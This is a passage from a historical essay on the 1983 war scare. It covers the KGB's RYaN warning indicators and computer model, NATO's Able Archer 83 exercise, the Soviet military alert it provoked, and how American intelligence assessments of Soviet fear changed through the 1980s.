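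The list grew all the same. In October 1983 Kryuchkov spoke of seven binders of possible indicators. The final version had 292 entries. Miles dates its completion to 1986, although Schaefer dates a catalogue of the same length to 1984 or 1985. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the entries, or 77 per cent, "to varying degree". Fischer points out that nobody knows what this meant. It could have meant that the Stasi had someone watching, or that the watchers had seen something.

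Many of the signs also have innocent causes. A budget deadline can fill a car park, and a hospital shortage can prompt a blood drive. Fischer thinks some entries came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival sees the world and behaves as one does. The Warsaw Pact would have stockpiled oil and slaughtered cattle before a war, so the KGB watched for NATO doing the same. He thinks the whole approach suited an earlier age, when countries needed weeks to mobilise, and that the KGB's researchers may have based it on the German invasion of 1941.

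Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, writing in the same collection, rates the full catalogue of indicators more highly than the short version Gordievsky published. RYaN officers had, for example, identified two presidential aircraft fitted with electronics that would work during a nuclear war. Officers who watched missile depots and military communications might also have seen real preparations. It was hard to know how much weight to give a change at a missile depot compared with one at a blood bank. Fischer found no ranking or numerical weighting of the indicators in the Stasi's papers, and no number of signs at which the watchers would conclude that an attack was coming.

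### A computer model of the balance of power

The KGB also used the name RYaN for a computer model. Officers abroad watched indicators for signs that an attack was being prepared, while analysts in Moscow used the model to estimate when the United States might be tempted to attack. They assumed it might attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. According to PFIAB, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979, after advising the Politburo that it could no longer assess the overall balance without one.

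The model had about 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

The programmers set American power at a fixed 100 and measured Soviet power against it. They considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred a margin up to 70. Below 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The KGB had at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score. By 1984 the score was 45.

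PFIAB also repeats a claim, whose source is censored, that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. Such an attack would have been closer to preventive than pre-emptive, since the score could fall simply because the Soviet economy was doing badly, without any new American decision. But the board found no link between the model and Soviet operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared any response to the model's results.

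We do not know how seriously the Politburo took the number. The board suspected it impressed the members, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and might trust a figure that looked scientific. But each of the 40,000 weights was somebody's judgement, and no one could test whether a country scoring 45 was in more danger than one scoring 60. Jones and colleagues think the board's new details about the model probably came from Gordievsky, who worked in London, not at the institute that built it.

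### How the reports fed the fear

Gordievsky described RYaN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack, and officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it meant anything. Headquarters took the reports as evidence, became more alarmed and asked for more. A 1988 CIA assessment, which Jones and colleagues quote, attributed RYaN to "high-level political concern" and not only to the intelligence services, so the leaders' own fear could produce reports that seemed to confirm it.

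According to PFIAB, none of the political officers who concentrated on RYaN at the KGB's London station believed that an attack was near. Two of them complained to the station chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy headquarters.

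American intelligence may have unintentionally added to the problem. Some double agents working for the United States passed material on American military programmes and strategy to Soviet intelligence. The FBI observed that a reader could take some of it as a sign that Washington was able and willing to strike first. The bureau also noticed that Soviet officers searched harder for American military plans from 1982 onwards, but it did not discover that the KGB had set up a large RYaN unit inside the United States.

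The evidence for the circle is weaker than its fame suggests. If Gordievsky was also the board's source on the London station, both accounts come from him. No RYaN report from November 1983 has been found, and the monthly summaries that survive, from 1986 to 1989, are fairly calm. One describes Able Archer 87, a later exercise in the same series, and notes that NATO had practised nuclear consultations "in the context of the exercise". Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, dismissed RYaN as window dressing, a stream of reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Reports from 1983, when fear was greater, may have been less calm, but nobody without access to the Russian archives can check.

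By August 1984 the KGB had apparently noticed part of the problem. Shapkin warned the Stasi not to be deceived by a large number of Western measures and the signs that pointed to them. The KGB had also decided not to give the stations the list of indicators, which officers could have simply repeated in their reports to Moscow. Each selected officer would instead receive one or two tasks in each of the five areas, partly for secrecy and partly, as Wolf noted, to "avoid boilerplate language".

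### Was RYaN working in 1983?

Miles argues that historians have greatly exaggerated the importance of RYaN. In his view, it was still a research project in 1983 and could not have brought the Soviet Union close to war. The KGB ran it from a research institute rather than an operational directorate, and until early 1985 its papers usually called RYaN a "problem" to be solved. Much of the work involved using computers to combine masses of intelligence quickly enough to give warning. In February 1983 Erich Mielke of the Stasi complained that the proposed criteria for detecting a surprise were too narrow. That October Kryuchkov told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes the Stasi's note of the talks, dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began.

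Many people who worked on RYaN did not believe in it. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, called it a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Soviet Communist Party, said in 1985 that American computers often mistook flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet missiles, and saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. Even Gordievsky said that professional intelligence officers did not take the warning system seriously. Wolf's account calls for some caution, since he wrote it after the Stasi had destroyed most of his branch's files. Surviving documents show that he obeyed the KGB and helped build an elaborate warning system of his own, with a situation centre, annual drills and safe houses for agents in West Germany.

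The February 1983 directive is the main difficulty for Miles's argument. He describes it as preliminary instructions to some posts, but the stations had tasks with deadlines before Able Archer and had to report every two weeks. They had also gone on alert when Brezhnev died, a year before the exercise. So the KGB was already collecting signs of an attack in 1983, although it had not agreed on how to interpret them.

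Miles is therefore persuasive on his main point, that Soviet leaders had no finished RYaN system to warn them of an attack and that the KGB's own experts would not have trusted one. But an unfinished system was not necessarily safer. Reports of unusual activity reached Moscow before anyone had settled which signs mattered or how often they appeared in normal times. The people reading the reports had to judge this for themselves, and in 1983 some of them were already afraid.

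### False alarms and the starting belief

A simple calculation shows how much the reader's own fear could matter. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that a set of warning signs appears in 90 per cent of the weeks in which an enemy really is preparing to attack, and in only 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. That would be a much better set than the KGB is likely to have had. If p is the chance that the reader gave to an attack before seeing the signs, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he should give to it afterwards:

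0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

An analyst who thinks an attack very unlikely might put the chance that one is being prepared this week at 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 such weeks, he would expect one real preparation, which would probably produce the signs, and about 500 ordinary weeks in which they also appeared. So when the signs appear, the chance that an attack is coming is still only about 0.2 per cent.

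An analyst who already puts the chance at 1 in 20 would expect 10,000 weeks to include 500 weeks of real preparations, 450 of them with the signs, and 9,500 ordinary weeks, 475 with the signs. After reading the same report, he should put the chance of an attack at 450 in 925, or about 49 per cent.

Both analysts reasoned correctly from the same signs, which multiplied the odds of an attack by 18 in each case. Their estimates, 0.2 and 49 per cent, differ only because they began with different beliefs about how likely an attack was. A better list of signs would not have closed the gap, because the first analyst would still put the chance below 2 per cent even if the signs appeared in only one ordinary week in 200. Soviet leaders had formed their starting belief from the memory of 1941, the American build-up and perhaps the score of 45, none of which could show whether an attack was coming in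 a particular week.

The KGB could have corrected this by using its fortnightly reports, which also covered quiet periods, to check how often blood drives and full car parks occurred when nothing was wrong. There is no sign that anyone did, and Fischer found that the Stasi and the KGB apparently never dealt fully with the problem of false alarms.

The vicious circle would have made the error worse. Suppose a second station reports the same signs. If it found them independently, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 18, and the fearful analyst's estimate should go up from 49 to about 94 per cent. But suppose Moscow, alarmed by the first report, had asked the second station to look for exactly those signs and would not accept a doubtful answer. If the station reported them only for that reason, the second report adds almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay near 49 per cent.

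## What happened during Able Archer 83?

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practise decisions and messages without moving large forces. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, held Able Archer every autumn to rehearse the change from conventional to nuclear war. The KGB was watching for that change. In its February 1983 directive on RYaN, it had named NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable step in immediate preparations for an attack, and Able Archer consisted largely of such consultations.

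Able Archer 83 was the last exercise in Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series that included real troop movements. According to the National Security Archive, Marshal Ustinov said the series involved 300,000 people between Norway and Turkey. An American air force magazine reported 40,000 soldiers from five countries. The two figures probably cover different sets of exercises. The largest American contribution was Reforger 83, which rehearsed flying reinforcements to West Germany for a land war. In Able Archer, NATO's staffs practised what they would do if that war went badly.

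### The imaginary war

In NATO's script, the alliance was Blue and its enemy, a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, was Orange. As the National Security Archive (2016) retells it, the crisis began in February 1983 with a change of leaders in Moscow. The new leaders backed Iran, Syria and South Yemen against the West, while their failing economy left them unable to support their allies in Eastern Europe. In August Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc, asked several NATO countries for help, and Orange invaded it. Orange attacked Finland on 31 October and Norway the next day. By 4 November it was fighting NATO on every front, and on 6 November it began using chemical weapons.

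All this was background that the players read before they started. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, published a summary by SHAPE's historian, Gregory Pedlow, which gives the course of the exercise itself:

| Date | Events in the exercise |
|---|---|
| 7 November | Play begins after three days of imaginary fighting. NATO's Supreme Commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons. |
| 8 November | In the morning he requests a limited first use against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Approval comes in the evening. |
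| 9 November | The imaginary weapons strike in the morning. Orange keeps attacking, and late in the day he requests a second round. |
| 10 November | Approval comes in the afternoon. |
| 11 November | The second round takes place in the morning, and the exercise ends on schedule. |

A British officer, Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, played the Supreme Commander. Small groups of staff in Washington, in London and at NATO, called response cells, answered as governments would have. Because the script included chemical attacks, some players moved to an alternative war headquarters in West Germany and worked in helmets, gas masks and protective suits.

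The National Security Archive describes the second round as full-scale nuclear war. Pedlow's summary calls it only "follow-on use", and other evidence suggests the script was fairly restrained. According to a US Air Force report written three weeks later, the Supreme Commander had decided beforehand to reduce the level of the nuclear exchange. Pedlow found that the exercise contained less nuclear play than in earlier years because it started from a lower level of crisis.

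### Two sets of dates

Pedlow, the US Air Force report and PFIAB all date the exercise to 7–11 November. But the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Able Archer quotes a British intelligence report of March 1984 that gives 2–11 November. Gordievsky also said it started on 2 November. Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, remembered it starting on 3 November.

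Jones thinks the earlier dates come from the script, in which the imaginary war was under way before the exercise started. He debated this with Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in an exchange of letters published as *War Scare* (2017). Barrass accepted that the nuclear part began on 7 November but found 2–11 November more helpful, because the Soviet General Staff had ordered some of its forces to go on higher alert on 2 November. On this reading, the longer dates fit the Soviet reaction better than they fit the exercise.

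The difference affects what the Soviet military could have been reacting to. If play began on 7 November, Soviet aircraft had been on alert for five days before NATO's staffs first asked about nuclear weapons. PFIAB and the British report mention "pre-exercise communications" that moved forces on paper from normal readiness to General Alert. If NATO transmitted these in the first days of November, Soviet listeners could have heard an alert building up before the official start. Pedlow, though, treats everything before 7 November as part of the written script. Soviet commanders could also have acted early without overhearing anything, because they already expected the exercise some time between 3 and 11 November.

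### What was new in 1983

Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, later called Able Archer 83 "a standard exercise". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, thought it very rare to rehearse the steps up to general war and could not remember anything like it since the 1960s. Both were speaking from memory about six years after the exercise. The documents show a routine exercise with several changes, some of which an eavesdropper would have noticed.

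The changes to the messages matter most, since messages were what Soviet listening posts could pick up. According to the British report, NATO had substantially altered the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters also sent more messages to the units below them. Soviet listeners who had followed earlier Able Archers would therefore have picked up unfamiliar traffic. According to a text that Gordievsky published, Moscow told the KGB's London station on 5 November to watch for new channels of communication as a possible sign of an attack.

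The moves through the alert phases were new as well. In previous years, NATO's forces had been at General Alert, on paper, throughout the exercise. In 1983 they moved up to it from normal readiness, as they would in a real crisis.

The script also had a longer conventional phase, which brought in American B-52 bombers. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran them, sent nine officers to five headquarters to advise on their use. The B-52s were dropping conventional bombs in the scenario, but the players repeatedly called their flights "strikes", a word that suggested nuclear weapons. The US Air Force report described the bombers' role as a "sensitive, political issue" and raised concern about what an outsider might conclude from hearing the word on an insecure line. There is no sign that a Soviet listener heard it.

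Jones adds the airlift to the list of unusual features. American aircraft flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe for Autumn Forge in about 170 flights and kept radio silence over the Atlantic, which made the airlift look more like mobilisation. Some of the deployments lasted until 15 November, so extra American troops were still in Europe during Able Archer. But this was the fifteenth Reforger exercise, so the Soviet military had seen most of it before, and 27 observers attended under the Helsinki agreement of 1975, which was meant to make exercises less alarming.

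The evidence is weakest for the best-known detail, the dummy warheads. PFIAB wrote that "we are told" some American aircraft practised handling nuclear warheads and taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummies, but it gave no date, place or source. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that the dummies fooled Soviet spies, for which PFIAB offers no evidence. Barrass objects that PFIAB had plainly not looked into the matter, and that such drills went on all year. Some indirect support comes from a 1989 memorandum by Perroots, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). He recalled that Ramstein and other bases were running local tests that week in which crews simulated preparing combat aircraft for war, though he did not mention dummy warheads.

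Jones also cites an American sergeant who remembered taking Pershing missiles, without their warheads, out to the woods around Ulm, Schwäbisch Gmünd and Heilbronn. Barrass replies that this memory has no date either. The missiles would have been the older Pershing 1A, which could not reach the Soviet Union. Some American units therefore probably practised with real equipment around the time of Able Archer, but nobody has shown that they did so as part of the exercise.

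### Were Reagan and Thatcher supposed to take part?

McFarlane told an American journalist in 1989 or 1990 that he had helped to make the exercise less alarming. Someone, probably in the Defense Department, had pointed out that the Russians were anxious and that an exercise involving American leaders might frighten them. McFarlane said he discussed this with Weinberger, and they agreed there should be "some very obvious missing players". So Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out. Many accounts repeat the story, and The World presents it as fact.

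McFarlane's account of Reagan being withdrawn from the exercise may not be true. Weinberger did not remember any conversation about it, and said that McFarlane's memory exceeded his own "in many instances". Around the same time, McFarlane told PFIAB that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer while he was in office, which is hard to reconcile with his having changed who took part. Pedlow wrote that NATO never planned to involve national leaders. In McFarlane's favour, Pentagon officials who reviewed another large NATO exercise in March 1983 had asked for more senior players from Washington next time. Somebody could have proposed a part for Reagan that autumn, but no document records an invitation or a decision to withdraw it.

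Reagan did not take part. Neither did Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, although she does in some popular accounts. Britain's Ministry of Defence supplied a small response cell, whose staff answered for the imaginary government.

### The Soviet response

Most of what historians know about the Soviet response comes from American intelligence, and censors have removed many of the details that would show how the Americans learned it.

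**Intelligence collection.** From 1 November, technical intelligence units from the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland had orders to concentrate on the exercise. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, probably to see whether American warships were moving forward. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reported that figure, which is probably sound because NATO radars could track aircraft over open sea. PFIAB said the number was significantly higher than in earlier years but did not give the earlier numbers.

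The KGB's part is less certain. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to KGB stations in Western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases and implying that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. There was no such alert. PFIAB repeated the account, but nobody has published the telegrams, and Gordievsky is the only public source for them.

The alert of Soviet air units in East Germany is the best-documented measure, because American officials recorded it while it was happening. *Air Units Alerted* (1983), an article in the secret National Intelligence Daily, reported on 10 November that the units had been on alert since 2 November in response to Able Archer. Soviet fighters there had gone on alert for NATO exercises and Soviet holidays before, but this alert was "unusual in breadth" and included the strike aircraft. Commanders had orders to do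 everything quietly, as if it were routine training, and their staffs still attended the celebrations for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

According to Perroots's memorandum, which drew on a National Security Agency report, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions had to man their command posts around the clock. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to the whole Soviet force in East Germany, at least 108 fighter-bombers were on alert. PFIAB added that about a third of the air units in some larger group took similar measures, but censors have blacked out which group.

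The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland went on alert the same day. According to a second National Security Agency report, dated 2 December, Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, ordered the alert, which covered every unit and included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". This is the most alarming item on the list, but the original report is still secret, and the public knows these words only because Perroots quoted them in his memorandum. The State Department published the memorandum in 2021 and later withdrew it (National Security Archive, 2025).

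A directive of October 1983 set time limits of 25 minutes for loading one nuclear weapon onto an aircraft and 40 minutes for loading two. The 4th Air Army apparently rehearsed the new procedures that month while Marshal Ogarkov inspected it. Some of what the Americans detected in November may have been the next stage of this training, though that would not explain why the order came from the head of the air forces.

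PFIAB listed, in a single line, the transport of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. Most of the surrounding text is blacked out, so readers can't tell how many weapons moved, where, or how the Americans found out. The board had access to all the intelligence and stated this without qualification, but no other public source confirms it.

According to PFIAB, Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Perroots dated the start of the stand-down slightly earlier, to after the evening of 2 November. The Americans missed it at first because the period included a weekend and the anniversary of the Revolution on Monday 7 November, when few Soviet pilots would have flown anyway.

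On about 9 November, overhead photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air-defence alert at a base in East Germany. This was the only sign that led the American warning system to react. The photographs are strong evidence of the alert, but fighters on air-defence alert are there to shoot down attackers, so the alert fits a fear of being attacked better than a plan to attack.

General Viktor Yesin dealt with the SS-20s at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces in 1983. In an interview that the National Security Archive published in 2018, he recalled that these missiles and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" during the exercise, and that headquarters received news of it every six or eight hours. He was highly confident that Ogarkov spent the exercise's climax in the armed forces' protected command post. But he said the crews "didn't have to get close to the launch",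 and he remembered less tension than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he had served in Cuba.

Yesin was in a position to know, but he was speaking long afterwards and no published Soviet document supports him. American intelligence saw nothing of the kind, and CIA officials who commented on Perroots's memorandum in 1989 wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had joined the air units on alert. Their view does not settle the matter, because the SS-20s were mobile and hard to find. According to the National Security Agency's history, which the National Security Archive quotes, American overhead photography spotted them only by "an occasional lucky accident".

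The list is also incomplete. Censors have removed seven whole paragraphs on "other unusual Soviet military moves" from PFIAB's account. Jones suspects that the missing text would make the episode look more dangerous. Barrass doubts it, because the board knew what the paragraphs said when it reached its published conclusions. He thinks the deletions mostly protect sources. Either way, American intelligence saw no sign that the Warsaw Pact was preparing for war on a large scale.

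### When did the alert end?

On 10 November the National Intelligence Daily reported that the alert was to continue through 11 November. The National Security Agency's December report also dated the 4th Air Army's alert to 2–11 November. But PFIAB wrote that the Soviet military had evidently withdrawn the alert by 11 November, and that flight training in East Germany was back to normal that day. Yesin recalled only that the missile forces lowered their alert afterwards.

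The accounts differ by a day at most, but NATO's second simulated strike took place on the morning of the 11th. Soviet commanders had relaxed before the exercise was over if their pilots had resumed normal training by then, but had waited for NATO to finish if the alert lasted all day. The American bulletin gave the alert's end date a day in advance, so Soviet commanders had probably set it to match the exercise's timetable. This suggests that the alert was a precaution with a time limit, which commanders convinced that an attack was coming would have had no reason to set.

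### Perroots's advice

On the morning of 5 November, at Ramstein air base in West Germany, Perroots read the National Security Agency's first report on the alert in East Germany. Until then little had seemed strange to him. Soviet listening units had not returned to their barracks after the earlier Autumn Forge exercises, but the Soviet military always watched Able Archer closely. According to later reporting, a squadron at Neuruppin had asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, probably the one intended for war.

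Perroots told General Billy Minter, who commanded the US air forces in Europe, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter had the authority to raise his force's alert level and asked whether he should. Perroots answered that they would watch carefully but that there was not enough evidence to justify raising it, and Minter left it unchanged.

Perroots did not yet know about the 4th Air Army, because that report came four weeks later, or about the orders the KGB had given its officers under RYaN. Nobody had noticed that the Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. In his memorandum, Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given had he known what he found out later.

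A real American alert would have been hard to tell apart from the exercise. In the exercise, Minter's forces were already at State Orange, one of NATO's higher alert levels, and crews at several bases were pretending to prepare aircraft for war. If he had ordered them to do it for real, Soviet observers would have seen armed aircraft at the same bases and heard the same alert level on the radio. According to Perroots, Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from State Orange. And when the KGB asked its stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, the alert would have been real.

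The Soviet air forces would then have had good reason to arm more squadrons, and Minter good reason to respond. How far this would have gone is guesswork. The Soviet missile crews were not close to launching, by Yesin's account, and only the political leaders could release the codes. But the alerts could have kept rising even if neither side wanted a war, since each could have pointed to real preparations by the other.

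Perroots's advice kept the Americans from giving Soviet commanders a reason to extend their alert. Jones and colleagues suggest that it may have ended the war scare, but that probably overstates its effect, because the Soviet alert seems to have had an end date already.

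## What did American intelligence conclude, and why did its answer change?

### What Washington missed

On 10 November 1983, the day before Able Archer ended, officials in Washington could read in a secret bulletin that Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on alert. The President's Daily Brief, Reagan's morning intelligence summary, did not include this news, and according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), no issue from that period mentioned the exercise. American warning staffs took nearly a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, and they learned how far the alert had extended only two weeks or more after the exercise. In his memorandum, which the State Department later printed, Perroots said one reason was that the most closely held intercepts did not go electronically to the American intelligence centre at Boerfink in West Germany. He fixed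 this afterwards.

Analysts who studied the alert called it unusual but not militarily significant. They reasoned that there would have been more signs if Soviet leaders had seriously feared an attack. PFIAB found that when the analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed, and so mistakenly treated missing information as evidence that the Soviets were not alarmed.

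American analysts also did not know what would convince Soviet leaders that a strike was imminent. They admitted this in a long-planned comparison of the two sides' nuclear forces, which the Defense Department and the CIA completed on 14 November. They also admitted to implicitly assuming that "Soviet assessments are similar to our own" (both quoted in National Security Archive, 2013). This was mirror-imaging, which Fischer also found in the KGB's list of indicators.

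In late December a CIA paper set out the view that most American analysts would hold for years. According to the paper, Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war to stop the new missiles, divide NATO and push Washington towards a softer policy. The analysts thought Soviet leaders were really worried about the balance of power five to ten years ahead. This was reasonable, since most of the American weapons that Moscow feared were still years from deployment. But the paper also contained reports that fitted the analysts' view less well. One Western visitor said Andropov had written to all party organisations in October that the fatherland was truly in danger, and another had encountered "an obsessive fear of war" in Moscow.

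### The British warning

In March 1984 the British government shared an intelligence report that took the Soviet fear seriously. Censors have removed most of PFIAB's account of it, but according to a fragment the State Department printed, Gordievsky had witnessed what he saw as Soviet paranoia about an American first strike. The report was unpopular with American intelligence officers, and some officials in Britain's Ministry of Defence doubted it too.

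The British Foreign Office was sure that something was wrong. It sent the ambassador, Oliver Wright, to see Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior official at the State Department. The department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet alarm was a propaganda campaign, and one of its officers gave Eagleburger a sceptical account meant, as he later told PFIAB, to "discourage the British". Wright weakened his case by being unclear about the events, and the aide who knew them best was abroad.

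Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office was using the episode to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. They may have been partly right about the motive, since Fischer found that Margaret Thatcher tried to use the scare to influence Reagan's thinking about the Soviet Union. But a government can use a true report for political ends, so the suspicion wasn't a reason to think the report was false.

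The warning did at least prompt a review. Hugh Montgomery, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote in May that the American agencies had begun examining Soviet moves in detail "in response to British concerns". In March, a vice-chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, had circulated a memorandum. According to the National Security Archive, the memorandum's heavily censored text suggests that some officials already thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises.

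### The estimate of May 1984

The review produced a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies on a pressing question. It is dated 18 May 1984, six months after Able Archer. Its main author was Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. He and his colleagues wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States".

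American analysts thought each of several recent events had its own military or political purpose. These events included a large naval exercise in the Norwegian Sea, an unprecedented series of SS-20 launches and Soviet attempts to change the rules for the air corridors to Berlin. The analysts thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and mobilise the peace movement. They knew that the KGB had told its officers to look for signs of a first strike, but believed this reflected the same propaganda being repeated within the Soviet security services.

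Ermarth and his colleagues doubted that Moscow had really feared an attack, partly because they had seen no general mobilisation. They argued that Moscow would not have limited its heightened readiness to "selected air units" during Able Archer if it had thought a NATO attack possible at the time. But a Soviet commander who feared an attack might have readied only a few units, quietly, because he also feared that a large mobilisation would provoke one. Some intelligence officials later told PFIAB that this could be what the West had seen. Ermarth and his colleagues could not rule it out, because they did not specify what a frightened but cautious Soviet military would have done. The partial alert could not prove fear either, since it would also fit routine caution.

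The second was any tone of fear in private diplomatic exchanges over the previous six months. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov had warned Averell Harriman of war through miscalculation. But that conversation took place in June 1983, outside those six months, and Harriman was a private citizen. Still, it shows that at least one Soviet leader expressed such worries in private.

The analysts were more cautious later in the document. They conceded that the shrill propaganda might reflect a genuine worry about an attack in the near future. Such a worry could arise, they wrote, if Soviet officers assumed that the United States shared their belief in surprise, in striking first and in hiding an attack behind an exercise. The analysts admitted that they had inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind. They had also been unable to study in detail how Moscow read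 recent NATO exercises, including Able Archer, although Moscow's reading of Able Archer was much of what they had to judge.

The State Department then prepared a version of the estimate for NATO governments, including the British, and cut every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it. The governments that had taken part in the exercise, and would do so again, therefore did not learn from the estimate that the exercise had worried Moscow. The National Security Archive suggests the omission may be one reason NATO's senior participants later remembered no war scare.

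### Casey's "stunning array of indicators"

William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent a different assessment to Reagan and his most senior advisers on 19 June 1984. His attack-warning staff had looked further back than Ermarth's team and found "a rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. They thought Soviet leaders had concluded that war was becoming more likely, and that the Pershing II had made Moscow less confident of getting warning of a sudden attack.

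Casey was not sure whether Moscow was preparing for a crisis or trying to influence American politics. But he offered a way to tell bluster from fear. Bluster is meant to hurt the opponent a great deal and the blusterer little, and the Soviet Union was putting a heavy burden on itself. It had kept army trucks away from the harvest, delayed the rotation of troops and switched tractor plants to making tanks, which left consumers and soldiers discontented. Casey wrote that these sacrifices gave Soviet expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness" that intelligence reports often missed.

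Sacrifices show that a government is serious, but they don't reveal its purpose. A state preparing to attack would make them too, as would one whose generals had won a budget dispute. Casey's staff were also doing something close to what the KGB did under RYaN, gathering signs from farms, factories and barracks to judge whether together they indicated preparation for war.

Ermarth and a colleague, David McManis, responded the next day with talking points for Casey's meetings with cabinet members. They suggested he say that he had not meant to imply any immediate danger of hostile Soviet action and that the May estimate was still the agencies' best judgement. The memorandum appeared in the *Washington Times* within about a month.

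Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, also doubted that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear strike, because, as PFIAB put it, "he knew how preposterous that was". But Soviet leaders did not have his inside knowledge of American intentions. He had a better argument when he asked why they had not raised the matter through diplomats in Washington.

McFarlane asked for another estimate, which the agencies finished in August. It was broader than the first, but its central judgement was almost word for word the same. The analysts listed many unusual Soviet measures and found ordinary reasons for nearly all of them. PFIAB later thought some of these explanations were mistaken. For example, the analysts had attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended.

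In August, the analysts were confident that they would detect Soviet preparations for a major war. But they acknowledged that the American warning system was designed to give at most one or two months' notice, and that they were less sure of detecting slow economic and domestic preparations. The national intelligence officer for warning complained that the draft was too categorical. Under the rules, he could not comment in the estimate itself, so he sent a memorandum to its drafter. His staff had little standing in such disputes because most were military officers on two-year postings who were not trained Soviet specialists.

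### A slow and partial change of mind

New evidence came from Gordievsky, who escaped to the West in 1985. That October, American officials with special access received a long report on what he had told the British, supported by KGB documents. Analysts had already judged it unlikely, in a separate estimate that July, that Moscow had meant such secret papers to reach Western intelligence. This weakened the theory that the KGB's orders were part of the propaganda, because propaganda has to reach its audience to work.

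A CIA study from June 1986, published by the National Security Archive in 2025, gave the scare more credence. The Archive quotes the CIA's admission that it could not tell how much of the scare Soviet security officials had invented or exploited, and how much was genuine fear of an approaching nuclear war. In December 1987, US intelligence agencies wrote that some Soviet leaders might have become more concerned, but that the top leaders generally had not seen a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect.

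In February 1988 the agencies accepted the reports about RYaN and wrote that some Soviet leaders had seen an increased threat of war. But this appeared in a restricted annex to an estimate of Soviet intelligence capabilities, and few policymakers would see the annex. In December a more widely distributed estimate repeated the old doubts, noting that Soviet leaders had not taken certain precautions that would be expected if they really feared an attack.

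PFIAB complained that the agencies had "seesawed". They had, but some of these judgements are compatible. A leader can believe that war is becoming more likely without expecting a surprise attack when there is no crisis. The May 1984 analysts had denied only an "imminent" danger, and much of the later argument was about how much that word ruled out.

### Perroots reopens the question

When Leonard Perroots retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in January 1989, he sent a memorandum to the director of the CIA, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and others about the alert he had seen from Ramstein. He said he had spent the six months after Able Archer "on a soapbox" about it. He had proposed moving the exercise away from 7 November, because the Soviet holiday on that date gave an innocent explanation for grounded aircraft every year.

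Perroots mainly objected to the argument that the Americans would have seen more if the alert had been real. He thought this "may be whistling through the graveyard", because Western collectors had been working as if in peacetime and might not have looked hard or widely enough. He also pointed out that Gordievsky had known nothing of the military alert, so the American evidence about the aircraft and Gordievsky's evidence about the KGB came from separate sources and were stronger together than either was alone. He was uncertain whether war had been a possibility at all.

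Ermarth was by then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, so he was responsible for sending the CIA's leaders a reply to criticism of his own estimate. In a covering note, which PFIAB quotes, he wrote that "the failing here was not grave". He stood by the 1984 analysts' conclusion that Moscow disliked Reagan's policies but was not preparing for a military confrontation.

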